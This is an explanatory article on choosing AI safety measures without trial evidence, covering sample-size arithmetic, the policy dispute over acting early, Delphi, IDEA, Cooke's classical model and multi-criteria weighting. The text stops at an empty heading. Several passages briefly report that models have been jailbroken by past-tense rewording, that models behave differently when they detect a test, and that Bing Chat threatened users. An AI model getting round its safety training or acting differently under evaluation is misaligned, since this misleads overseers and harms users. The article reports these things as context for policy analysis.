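# How AI safety measures are chosen without controlled evidence: expert judgement and its biases

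## Why AI safety measures are often set without trials

An AI safety measure is anything a developer or government does to reduce harm from an AI system, such as auditing it, limiting who may use it, blocking dangerous requests or delaying its release. A health regulator weighing a new treatment usually wants controlled evidence, which comes from comparing similar cases that did and did not receive the treatment. The strongest form is the randomized controlled trial, which assigns people or cases to conditions by chance, so that a difference in outcome is probably due to the treatment.

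For most AI safety measures, nobody has run a controlled comparison to test whether the measure prevents the harm it targets. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped produce, says there is limited evidence on how well current practices work in the real world. Developers and governments therefore rely on expert judgement to choose measures. Expert judgement is the considered opinion of people who know a subject on a question that the data do not settle.

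### What a trial of an audit would need

One decision a government faces is whether to require an outside audit before a company releases a powerful model. An audit is a formal review of a model's performance and impacts, or of an organisation's compliance with standards and procedures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the rules of six countries and the European Union as of February 2025. None fully required an independent risk assessment of the most advanced systems, and only China, the EU and South Korea required one in part.

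To find out by trial whether such a rule works, a government would gather a large number of planned releases, pick half of them by lot for an audit, let the rest go out without one, and count serious incidents in both groups. The arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose that one release in 100 leads to a serious incident and that an audit cuts this to one in 200 (both figures are invented). With incident rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the size of each group is

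n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The answer is about 4,700 releases per group. Sixteen developers signed the voluntary safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and each of them would have to release nearly 600 models. For a catastrophe that follows one release in 10,000, with the same halving, each group needs about 470,000.

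When disasters are rare, a clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. If every flight carried the same independent risk, nine safe flights would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to 28% per flight. Some feared harms from AI have no record at all. For risks that depend on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues had to work from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

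Model releases are also poor trial subjects because they affect one another. Someone refused by an audited model can turn to an unaudited one, so auditing some models also changes how the control group is used. A handful of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and even models from separate developers may share weaknesses. Thousands of products can therefore amount to only a few independent cases. If the feared harm would reach a whole society, there is no second society without the rule to use as a comparison.

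Trial results can also go out of date because attackers adapt. A pill that worked in its trial will mostly go on working, but a filter may stop working the week after someone publishes a way around it. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Once a trick like that circulates, the old success rate becomes less reliable because it was measured against attackers who have since changed their methods. It has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in the two, which further complicates trials.

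A control group can pose an ethical problem. To learn whether a safeguard keeps people from building weapons, an experimenter would have to give the unprotected model to people who might build them. The best systems also improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years, so the results of a trial with a long follow-up would describe models that most users had already stopped using. Outcomes are hard to count too, because developers keep much of what they know to themselves and incident reporting is limited.

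These obstacles are more serious for some harms than for others. Scams that use AI-generated voices happen often enough to measure, and a company could show a warning message to a random selection of its users and compare how many in each group lose money. The case for giving up on trials is strong only for harms that are rare, severe and spread across many people, which are the harms that the most expensive measures address.

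### Testing a safeguard and testing its effect on harm

Researchers can run good experiments on narrower questions, such as whether a filter blocks harmful requests. A tester collects a few hundred such requests, submits each to the model with the filter on and with it off, and compares the answers. This experiment is fully controlled and inexpensive, but it answers only a small part of the question of whether the filter lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

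Biological weapons show how large the remainder is. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, set out the steps between an intention and an attack: someone has a harmful idea, turns it into biological data such as a pathogen's genome, makes a live organism from the data, cultures and tests it, and disperses it. Very roughly, then,

chance of an attack = chance that someone tries × chance of getting the information × chance of making the agent × chance of releasing it

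with each factor conditional on the ones before. A filter acts on the second factor. If it halves that factor and leaves the rest alone, it halves the risk. If the same information is a web search away, it changes nothing. And if almost everyone who tries fails in the laboratory, it halves a number that was already tiny. The filter test cannot tell these cases apart.

One early experiment did use random assignment to study the information step. Peppin and colleagues recount that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, randomly assigned 45 participants to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study measured uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it, but only for planning on paper. At the end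 of 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical work that connected access to information with the later steps, though a trial has since put novices in a laboratory.

The same gap exists for less dramatic harms. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models with extra training to sound warm. These models made errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the same models without that training, but scored about the same on standard benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, call the assessment of some parts of AI systems "more an art than a science". They also describe how policymakers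 took up watermarking, which puts a hidden signal into AI-generated content, while it was still unclear whether the available methods could do what policymakers wanted.

Experiments can also test only part of what an audit does. A researcher could plant known flaws in a set of models, give the models to auditors and count how many flaws they find. This would be worth doing, especially because an audit that finds nothing may only mean that the auditors had too little access or time. But the experiment would not show what a company would do about bad results, or whether the disaster the audit was meant to prevent would ever have happened.

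### The dispute over acting early

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Because AI systems change quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, a government that acts early may entrench a useless or harmful measure, while one that waits may leave people exposed. They had already described the problem this way in the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which mentions two arrangements that may ease it. A company or government can agree in advance that new evidence of a risk will trigger a specific measure, or a regulator can require the developer to provide evidence of safety before release. Under either arrangement, someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

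People who want AI policy to rest on evidence have a good case. A safety measure takes resources whether or not it works, and a useless one can do harm if people relax because it is there. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in a 2024 essay that policymakers should meet a high standard of evidence before they adopt "highly committal" policy. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, argued something similar when he vetoed a state bill on AI safety. Part of the argument concerns marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing tools already allow, and the biological studies support this part. In 2023 one team had a few groups of students without scientific training plan an attack with language models, and concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. It had no comparison group with ordinary internet access. When the RAND researchers included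 one, the apparent effect was no longer visible.

But 45 people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the result applied to the models available at the time. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. A government that had based its policy on the earlier finding would have been relying on outdated evidence.

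Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but they object to requiring it before acting, for two reasons. First, they think the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively; Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure before those that are not, and much of the research comes from firms that regulation would affect. Second, tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more proof to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence".

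The history is a warning about motives, but a selective one, because it includes only cases in which the danger turned out to be real. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the essay's seventeen authors had commercial affiliations that it did not list. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not affect the argument about costs.

More usefully, they distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process regulation limits how developers do it, as a nutrition labelling requirement does. They argue that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because it produces the missing information. They list fifteen such process rules, including registration of advanced models, incident reporting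 and independent risk assessment. They answer the complaint that these rules would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what the rules require.

An outside audit can be a process rule or a substantive one. If the auditor only writes a report, the audit is a process rule and the argument for acting now is strong. If a bad report can stop a release, the audit is a substantive rule and the demand for evidence applies again. Casper and colleagues also treat the downsides of process rules as small, and call the downside of registration practically negligible. They are probably right about registration, but their view is an expert judgement that no trial supports.

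The two camps agree more about how to produce evidence than their rhetoric suggests. The 2024 essay called for a registry, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and incident reporting, although it gave regulators no particular role in them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a panel that the state's government commissioned, gives the evidence dilemma as its reason for exploring public transparency, access for outside researchers and reporting of adverse events. Bommasani and Casper were both in the writing group for the 2026 international report. The camps still disagree about burdensome measures such as bans, long delays and tight limits on access, and neither has trials to support its position on them.

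### Who decides, and on whose judgement

Developers make most of the decisions, including which tests and safeguards to use and when to release a model, and some have internal panels for this. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document that sets out how the company will manage serious risks. Many of these frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. The frameworks seldom include numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before a release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable, and no standardised external audit of whether companies follow their frameworks.

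Governments set legal duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act and California's 2025 transparency law, and some run institutes that test models. Standards bodies write general rules for managing risk, which the company frameworks do not yet fully match. Advisory panels give opinions but do not make the decisions. The panel for the international report, which has nominees from over 30 countries and organisations, gave only technical feedback, and the writers kept full discretion over the text.

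People who set safety measures without trials have to estimate something that no trial has measured, and they can do it well or badly. Structured elicitation collects and combines experts' judgements using questions, steps and a combining rule set in advance. The usual standard for probabilities is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated expert gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that there are no past data to calibrate against for catastrophic risk from highly advanced AI. They are right about one-off catastrophes, but experts also make predictions that anyone can score within a year or two.

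Three biases matter especially when experts cannot use outcomes to correct their judgements. Anchoring occurs when a number or description that someone has already seen influences a later estimate. An expert who has just read "one in ten" may give a higher figure than a colleague who has read "one in a thousand". Groupthink occurs when a group suppresses doubts and alternatives for the sake of agreement. A panel selection effect occurs when the result depends on who is asked. A company's own engineers and a group of outside biologists might rate the same audit quite differently, even if everyone answers honestly.

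## How structured elicitation turns opinions into estimates

Suppose a government wants to know how many of the next 100 releases of powerful AI models would lead to a serious incident if no outsider audited them. No data can settle this, so officials ask ten experts. The simplest method is to hold a meeting and record a number everyone can accept, but the most senior person may speak first and pull the others towards her figure, and a junior engineer who knows something important may keep quiet. The officials could instead ask one famous expert, but they would have no way to tell whether he estimates well.

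Structured elicitation replaces a meeting of experts with fixed steps, most of them each meant to reduce a particular error. The Delphi method is the oldest such procedure in wide use. The IDEA protocol, a later variant, lets the experts talk to each other, and Roger Cooke's classical model adds a test of the experts.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Their panel had seven members, four of them economists, according to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*. The panel estimated how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by three quarters. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds,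 the highest estimate was 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The estimates were now much closer together, but nobody could check whether they were more accurate.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) hoped the Delphi design would reduce three problems with ordinary meetings: dominant individuals, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform. A classical Delphi study begins with an open round in which panel members list the issues they think matter, and the organiser turns their lists into a questionnaire. The open round makes it harder for the organiser to impose a lopsided set of questions, but most studies skip it to save time.

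Each expert then answers privately. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, explain that anonymity lets people judge an idea without knowing the status of whoever proposed it. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters). The summary covers every answer, so the most vocal members get no extra weight. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires in which experts outside the middle half must defend their answers or reconsider them. The organiser shares their reasons anonymously with the whole panel, which gives one well-informed dissenter a chance to persuade the rest.

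The panel then answers again. Anonymity also helps here, because an expert can change her mind without losing face. When the answers stop changing much, the organiser takes the median or mean of the last round as the group's estimate. Dalkey, in *Delphi* (1967), preferred the median and did not ask for unanimity, because experts are under less pressure to conform when they don't have to agree.

The feedback can become an anchor, however, if experts move towards the panel's median only because others are there. Rowe and Wright tested this in 1996 by giving one group of participants only the averages, another only the reasons behind the estimates, and a third no feedback before they answered again. Participants who saw reasons changed their forecasts least readily, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. The other two groups made bigger changes, which did not tend to improve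 their forecasts. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend sending the panel reasons from every member along with the averages.

Extra rounds have limited value. In one experiment that Rowe and Wright review, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it rose until the fourth and then levelled off. People also drop out after each round, and those who leave may be the busiest rather than the worst. Rowe and Wright suggest three rounds, and warn against adding more to force a consensus on people who have good reasons to disagree.

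### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) explains the method for conservation scientists, who often need estimates for animal populations that haven't been counted. Before anyone gives an estimate, the organisers recruit perhaps 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, and specify the time, place and units in each question so that everyone answers the same one. They word questions as frequencies where they can, because "how many out of 100 releases" is harder to misunderstand than "how likely". They also hold back background figures until after the first round, since experts may anchor even on irrelevant numbers.

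In the investigation stage, each expert looks for evidence alone and may consult anyone except the other panel members. For a quantity, she then answers four questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The limits come before the best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Asking for the limits also makes the expert think about how the answer could be surprisingly low or high. The fourth question is meant to reduce overconfidence. An earlier experiment had found that experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level than when the organisers set one. The protocol drops this question when experts estimate the probability of a single event,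 because few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

Experts who choose different confidence levels produce ranges that are hard to compare, so the analyst stretches or shrinks them to a common level. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and common level S, the new limits are

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert expects 10 incidents and is 60% sure the number will fall between 4 and 20. Rescaling her range to a common confidence level of 80% widens it to between 2 and about 23. This assumes that a range grows in proportion to confidence, which is crude, but rescaling is mainly meant to put everyone's ranges on the same graph, and experts may correct the result in the next round.

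The discussion stage is the main difference from Delphi. Each expert sees a graph of all the estimates, labelled by codename, and a facilitator picks out contrasting estimates and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. The panel shares evidence, questions the reasoning and finds out whether people have read the question differently, without trying to reach agreement. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, which limits the influence of a persuasive speaker, and the analyst averages the results.

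Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one gave 0.50 or less, but the mean was 10.16 because the remaining answer was enormous. After discussion, three experts revised their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The discussion evidently helped, but the mean improved so much partly because it had been a poor summary of the first-round answers, whose median was already no more than 0.50.

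### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert equal weight. The classical model, which Cooke set out in a 1991 book, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. It is meant to counter overconfidence and deference to reputation. The experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their own field. They don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst does or soon will. In an American study of food-borne illness, for instance, one test question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016 (the answer was 200).

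For each question an expert usually gives three numbers: a 5% quantile, which she thinks the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a 50% quantile or median, and a 95% quantile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, the truth should fall into the four intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time over many questions. The calibration score compares these expected shares, p, with the shares that actually occurred, s:

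calibration score = 1 − F(2N·I(s,p)), where I(s,p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

N is the number of test questions, and I(s,p) is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones and grows as they move apart. F is the chi-square distribution function with 3 degrees of freedom, because any three of the four shares determine the fourth. The score is roughly the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were correct would do at least this badly by chance.

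If an expert answers ten test questions and the true values fall in the four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, the observed shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. I(s,p) is then about 0.044, multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 0.89, and the calibration score is about 0.83. For a second expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, I(s,p) is about 0.75, the product is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. Six of the ten true values fell outside the second expert's ranges, which should have contained 90% of them.

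With only ten questions, though, a small change in the results can change the score a lot. If one more true value had fallen outside the first expert's ranges at each end, her counts would be 2, 3, 3 and 2, and she would lose most of her score, dropping to about 0.10. The test also penalises excessive caution only lightly. An expert whose ranges are so wide that they contain all ten true values, five on each side of the median, still scores about 0.55.

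Cooke added an information score to keep experts from doing well with uselessly wide ranges. It measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are compared with a background distribution, such as one that spreads probability evenly over all the values considered. If pᵢ is the probability the expert assigns to each interval and rᵢ is the share of the background distribution in that interval, the score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ). The analyst then averages the scores over all the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100 with an even background, an expert with quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 scores about 0.23, and one with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15.

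An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Suppose the well-calibrated expert above gives the wide ranges and the badly calibrated one gives the narrow ranges. Their products are about 0.19 and 0.002, so the first gets 99% of the weight despite the wider ranges. If both had a calibration score of 0.83, the one with the narrow ranges would get five times the weight of the other. The information score therefore matters mostly when experts are about equally well calibrated.

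In the usual version, the analyst also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a minimum, chosen so that the combined panel scores best on the test questions. The analyst finally takes a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that this scoring satisfies a "proper scoring rule" condition in the long run, which means that experts do best on average by stating what they really believe.

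### Choosing a rule for combining estimates

Most panels have no test scores, so someone must choose another aggregation rule, and the choice can matter as much as the opinions. If four experts put the chance of a serious incident from one release at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the mean is 6.5%, the median is 3%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.9%. To calculate the last figure, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the four odds together, takes the fourth root and converts the result back into a probability.

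If the government requires an outside audit whenever the risk exceeds 2%, the mean and the median call for an audit and the geometric mean of odds does not. With a limit of 5%, only the mean calls for one. Nobody has changed an opinion in any of these cases. The rules also respond differently when one expert takes a more extreme view:

| Rule | Original estimates | Lowest becomes 0.001% | Highest becomes 60% |
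|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.5% | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% | 0.6% | 2.9% |

The mean makes sense if one of the experts probably understands the risk and the others do not, but nobody can tell which one. If each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, the mean is the chance of an incident. A single alarmed expert can raise the mean a great deal, which is useful if he has seen something the others missed but misleading if he is careless. The median is hard for any one person to move, but for the same reason it does not reflect how worried the most worried expert is.

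The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose members all have the same evidence and read it with some random error. It also has the advantage of being what statisticians call "externally Bayesian", which means the analyst gets the same estimate whether he combines the opinions before or after taking new evidence into account. If a new test result should multiply everybody's odds by ten, the panel's estimate becomes 16% either way. With the ordinary mean, it becomes 41% if he combines the opinions first and 29% if he combines them afterwards. But one expert who is far too confident that nothing can go wrong can drag the geometric mean down, as the middle column shows. This is a serious weakness for rare catastrophes, because the difference between estimates of one in a thousand and one in 100,000 may reflect little more than how people use small numbers.

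No rule for combining experts' estimates is best for every panel, but the organisers can at least fix the rule before they see the estimates. Otherwise, a company could pick a rule that lets its model pass.

Averaging the end points of experts' ranges can produce a range that none of them believes. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either of theirs. Averaging the two probability distributions instead keeps probability in both places and gives a range from near 0 to near 11. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) uses this example to argue that averaging end points is "a very common and rather severe mistake". In the *Salmonella* question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close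 to the true value of 200.

The standard IDEA protocol averages the end points of experts' intervals. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the evidence against this but keep the method for now because it is quick, participants understand it, and it requires no assumptions about the shape of each expert's distribution.

### Evidence on accuracy

The main evidence for Delphi comes from small experiments with checkable answers. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed studies that compared Delphi with averaging the answers of people who had not interacted. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, it did better in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures.

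Rowe and Wright reported in 2001 that only five of the 12 wins were statistically significant increases in accuracy over the rounds, and that two of those five may be analyses of the same data. The other seven fell short of statistical significance, held more often than not, or appeared only under certain conditions. In one study, accuracy rose for people working in their own field and fell for people outside it. The tally also leaves out how large the improvements were. In some experiments, a control group that answered again without feedback did as well as the Delphi group or better, so part of the benefit may come from people reconsidering their answers.

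Rowe and Wright point out that these experiments may also understate how well the method works. Many used students, asked them for facts such as the diameter of Jupiter, and gave them averages without reasons. Participants who don't know the subject can learn little from each other's guesses. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), an earlier report from RAND itself, was harsher, arguing that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had established its principles scientifically.

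It is also unclear whether discussion improves on Delphi's written feedback. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding one discussion stage made answers more accurate in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. In earlier comparisons of Delphi with a similar estimate-talk-estimate procedure, some results favoured discussion, several showed no difference and one favoured Delphi. Discussion can clear up a misread question, as it may have done with the starfish, but it also gives the most eloquent person a chance to sway the group.

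The classical model has better data, because every study that uses it includes test questions. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. They compared performance weights, which depend on experts' test scores, with equal weights. When scored on the same questions used to set the weights, performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 32 of the 33 studies. This is weak evidence about new questions, so they used cross-validation, setting the weights with about 80% of the questions and scoring the panel on the rest. With ten questions, they averaged the results over all 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights.

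Performance weights now performed better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that one-sided would occur about one time in a thousand. When Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, performance weights did better in 42 of them.

Performance weights did better overall than equal weights because they gave considerably more informative distributions. Cooke and colleagues estimate that doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. On calibration alone, performance weights did slightly worse on new questions, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights; a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Equal weights may therefore be a reasonable choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised.

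Asking for whole ranges also improved single-number predictions. The typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.46 times as large as the error from using the median of their equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times as large as the error from using the median of the performance-weighted one.

One objection to performance weights is that a good test score may be luck. Cooke and colleagues checked this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel, which removes any lasting difference between people. The gaps between good and bad experts were far larger in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, with odds against chance of at least a million to one. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, also report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, which is a strong reason not to rely on a single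 untested expert.

Cooke developed the method these papers assess, and it wins on the same measure it uses to set its weights. Earlier analyses by other researchers were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and a later analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference. Both analyses left out one question at a time. Cooke replies that this is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight on that question. His reply is reasonable, and the later, more favourable results are hard to dismiss. But all these analyses use answers to some test questions to predict performance on others. Almost nobody has checked the panels' estimates for the questions they met to answer, because panels usually meet when nobody can observe the answer.

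### Test questions and unprecedented AI risks

This gap matters more for AI than for ground beef. An analyst could ask AI experts to predict next quarter's benchmark scores or the number of incidents that a public database will record. Experts who do well may know a lot about recent trends but no more than their peers about the chance that a future model helps someone cause a pandemic, which depends on much besides software. If skill does not carry over, performance weights give the most influence to people who are good at a different task.

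Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, use panels of language models instead of people to estimate quantities whose true values nobody can observe, such as an attacker's chance of success. They therefore test the panels on something observable, the success rates of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. Panels built on two leading models were typically off by only about five percentage points. But on one of the three sets of tasks, the largest error was for an agent better than any the panel had seen, and forecasts about unprecedented systems nearly always require that kind of extrapolation.

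Lorenz and Fritz treat their tests as necessary conditions, so an estimator that fails one is disqualified, but one that passes them all could still be wrong in its other estimates. The same reasoning is the best defence of test questions for human experts. If the truth falls outside someone's 90% ranges six times out of ten on familiar questions, there is little reason to trust her ranges on unfamiliar ones. Test questions can therefore screen out bad estimators of AI risk, even if they are a poor guide to which of the remaining experts is best. In that case, a low pass mark with equal weights for everyone who passes would be preferable to the steep weights of the full classical model, though no study has compared the two for AI.

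As with long trials, models can change before a Delphi study finishes. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months.

Elicitation is also the wrong tool for some questions. The engineer Granger Morgan argued in a 2014 article on its use and abuse that it should build on the best available research, start only when that research is not enough to support a decision, and never serve as a cheap substitute for doing the research. By that standard, a government should not poll experts on whether a filter blocks harmful requests, because a tester can find out in an afternoon. Morgan also warned that people can know a subject thoroughly and still have no basis for predicting it, especially where the outcome depends on human behaviour. This warning applies to many AI risks, because they depend on what attackers choose to do.

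Citing Morgan, Hemming and colleagues limit elicitation to matters of fact, excluding value judgements, and advise publishing each expert's estimate next to the combined one. Readers would then see that the estimates from the four experts above differ by a factor of 200, which they could not tell from 6.5% or 1.9% alone. The 2% limit that triggered the audit is a value judgement. It depends on how much harm people are willing to accept and what they would give up to avoid it, so there is no correct answer to test experts against.

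## How options are weighed against several criteria

Choosing between safety measures takes several value judgements. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs might be quick to install but easy to get around, while an outside audit might find more problems but take months. People who agreed on all of this could still choose differently because they value safety, speed and cost differently. Multi-criteria decision analysis turns these preferences into numbers. A panel scores each option on several criteria, gives each criterion a weight, and combines the weighted scores.

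### The additive model

The simplest version adds up the weighted scores:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ

V is the overall value of an option, vᵢ is its score from 0 to 100 on criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1.

Before scoring the options, the panel has to decide what 0 and 100 mean. It can give 0 to the worst option on its list and 100 to the best, but with only two options, every score will be 0 or 100. It can instead use reference points from outside the list. For speed, 100 could stand for a measure that takes effect today and 0 for one that takes ten months. If every month of delay matters equally, a measure that takes one month scores 90 and one that takes six months scores 40.

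Suppose a panel gives the following scores, which are invented:

| Criterion | Input and output filters | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | 60 | 80 |
| Speed | 90 | 40 |
| Affordability | 70 | 50 |

With a weight of 0.5 on risk reduction and 0.25 on each of the others, the filters win by 70 to 62.5. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the audit wins by 73 to 64. To find where the order changes, let w be the weight on risk reduction and split the rest equally. The filters average 80 on the other two criteria and the audit averages 45, so the totals are equal when

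60w + 80(1 − w) = 80w + 45(1 − w)

which gives w = 35/55, or about 0.64. Two officials who accept every score in the table can still recommend different measures, but they can now see that they disagree about whether risk reduction deserves more than 64% of the weight. That is easier to argue about than a general preference for audits or filters.

The additive model also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, which can produce absurd results. Doing nothing would score 0 on risk reduction and 100 on both speed and affordability. With equal weights, it would get 66.7 overall and beat the audit, which would get 56.7. A panel can avoid this by setting a minimum score for risk reduction and discarding any option below it.

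Some analysts would also object to including affordability in the table. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, from the UK's Government Analysis Function, leaves cost out of the scoring and weighting and compares it with the total benefit at the end. If the panel does this and still gives risk reduction twice the weight of speed, the filters lead by 70 to 66.7 and are also cheaper, so officials face no trade-off. If risk reduction has eight times the weight of speed, the audit leads by about 12 points, and officials have to decide whether that lead is worth the extra money.

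### Where the weights come from

The weight a panel gives a criterion should depend on how much the options differ on it, as well as on how important it is. Even if everyone agrees that reducing risk matters more than speed, risk reduction should have little influence on the choice when all the options reduce risk by nearly the same amount. Swing weighting accounts for this by asking how much the gap between the worst and best performance on each criterion matters. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* treats swing weighting as the critical element of multi-criteria decision analysis.

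The panel imagines a measure that scores 0 on every criterion and decides which one it would most like to raise to 100. That improvement, or "swing", gets 100 points, and the panel rates the other swings against it. If the panel values cutting the delay from ten months to nothing half as much as the swing in risk reduction, speed gets 50 points. If affordability also gets 50, dividing each criterion's points by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for risk reduction and 0.25 each for speed and affordability.

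A weight therefore applies only to a particular scale. Suppose the officials redefine a speed score of 0 as a delay of 30 months instead of ten. The filters now score about 97 for speed and the audit scores 80. The speed scale covers three times as long a delay as before, so its weight should triple relative to the other two. The filters then score 80 overall and the audit 75. If the panel leaves the weights alone, the audit comes out ahead, by 72.5 to 71.7, although nobody has changed their mind about either measure.

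The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, uses comparisons between pairs to score options and weight criteria. Panel members judge how many times better one option is than another on each criterion, and how many times more important one criterion is than another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. The analyst then calculates the scores and weights that best fit these ratios. Comparing every pair also exposes contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

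The main objection to the process is rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. In the original version, the scores on each criterion add up to 1 across all the options. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, and filters are four times as good as an audit on speed but a third as good on risk reduction. The filters score 0.8 and 0.25, for an average of 0.525, and the audit averages 0.475. If a second supplier then offers an identical filter, the scores on each criterion are divided among three options. Each filter's average falls to 0.32 and the audit's falls to 0.36, so the audit now ranks first.

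A method is hard to defend if it switches its recommendation from a filter to an audit because a second company has started selling the same filter. Analysts can prevent this particular reversal by dividing each score by the best option's score instead of by the total. In swing weighting, if the scales run from the worst option on the list to the best, a new option outside that range stretches the scale, and the panel has to set the weights again.

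### Biases in weighting

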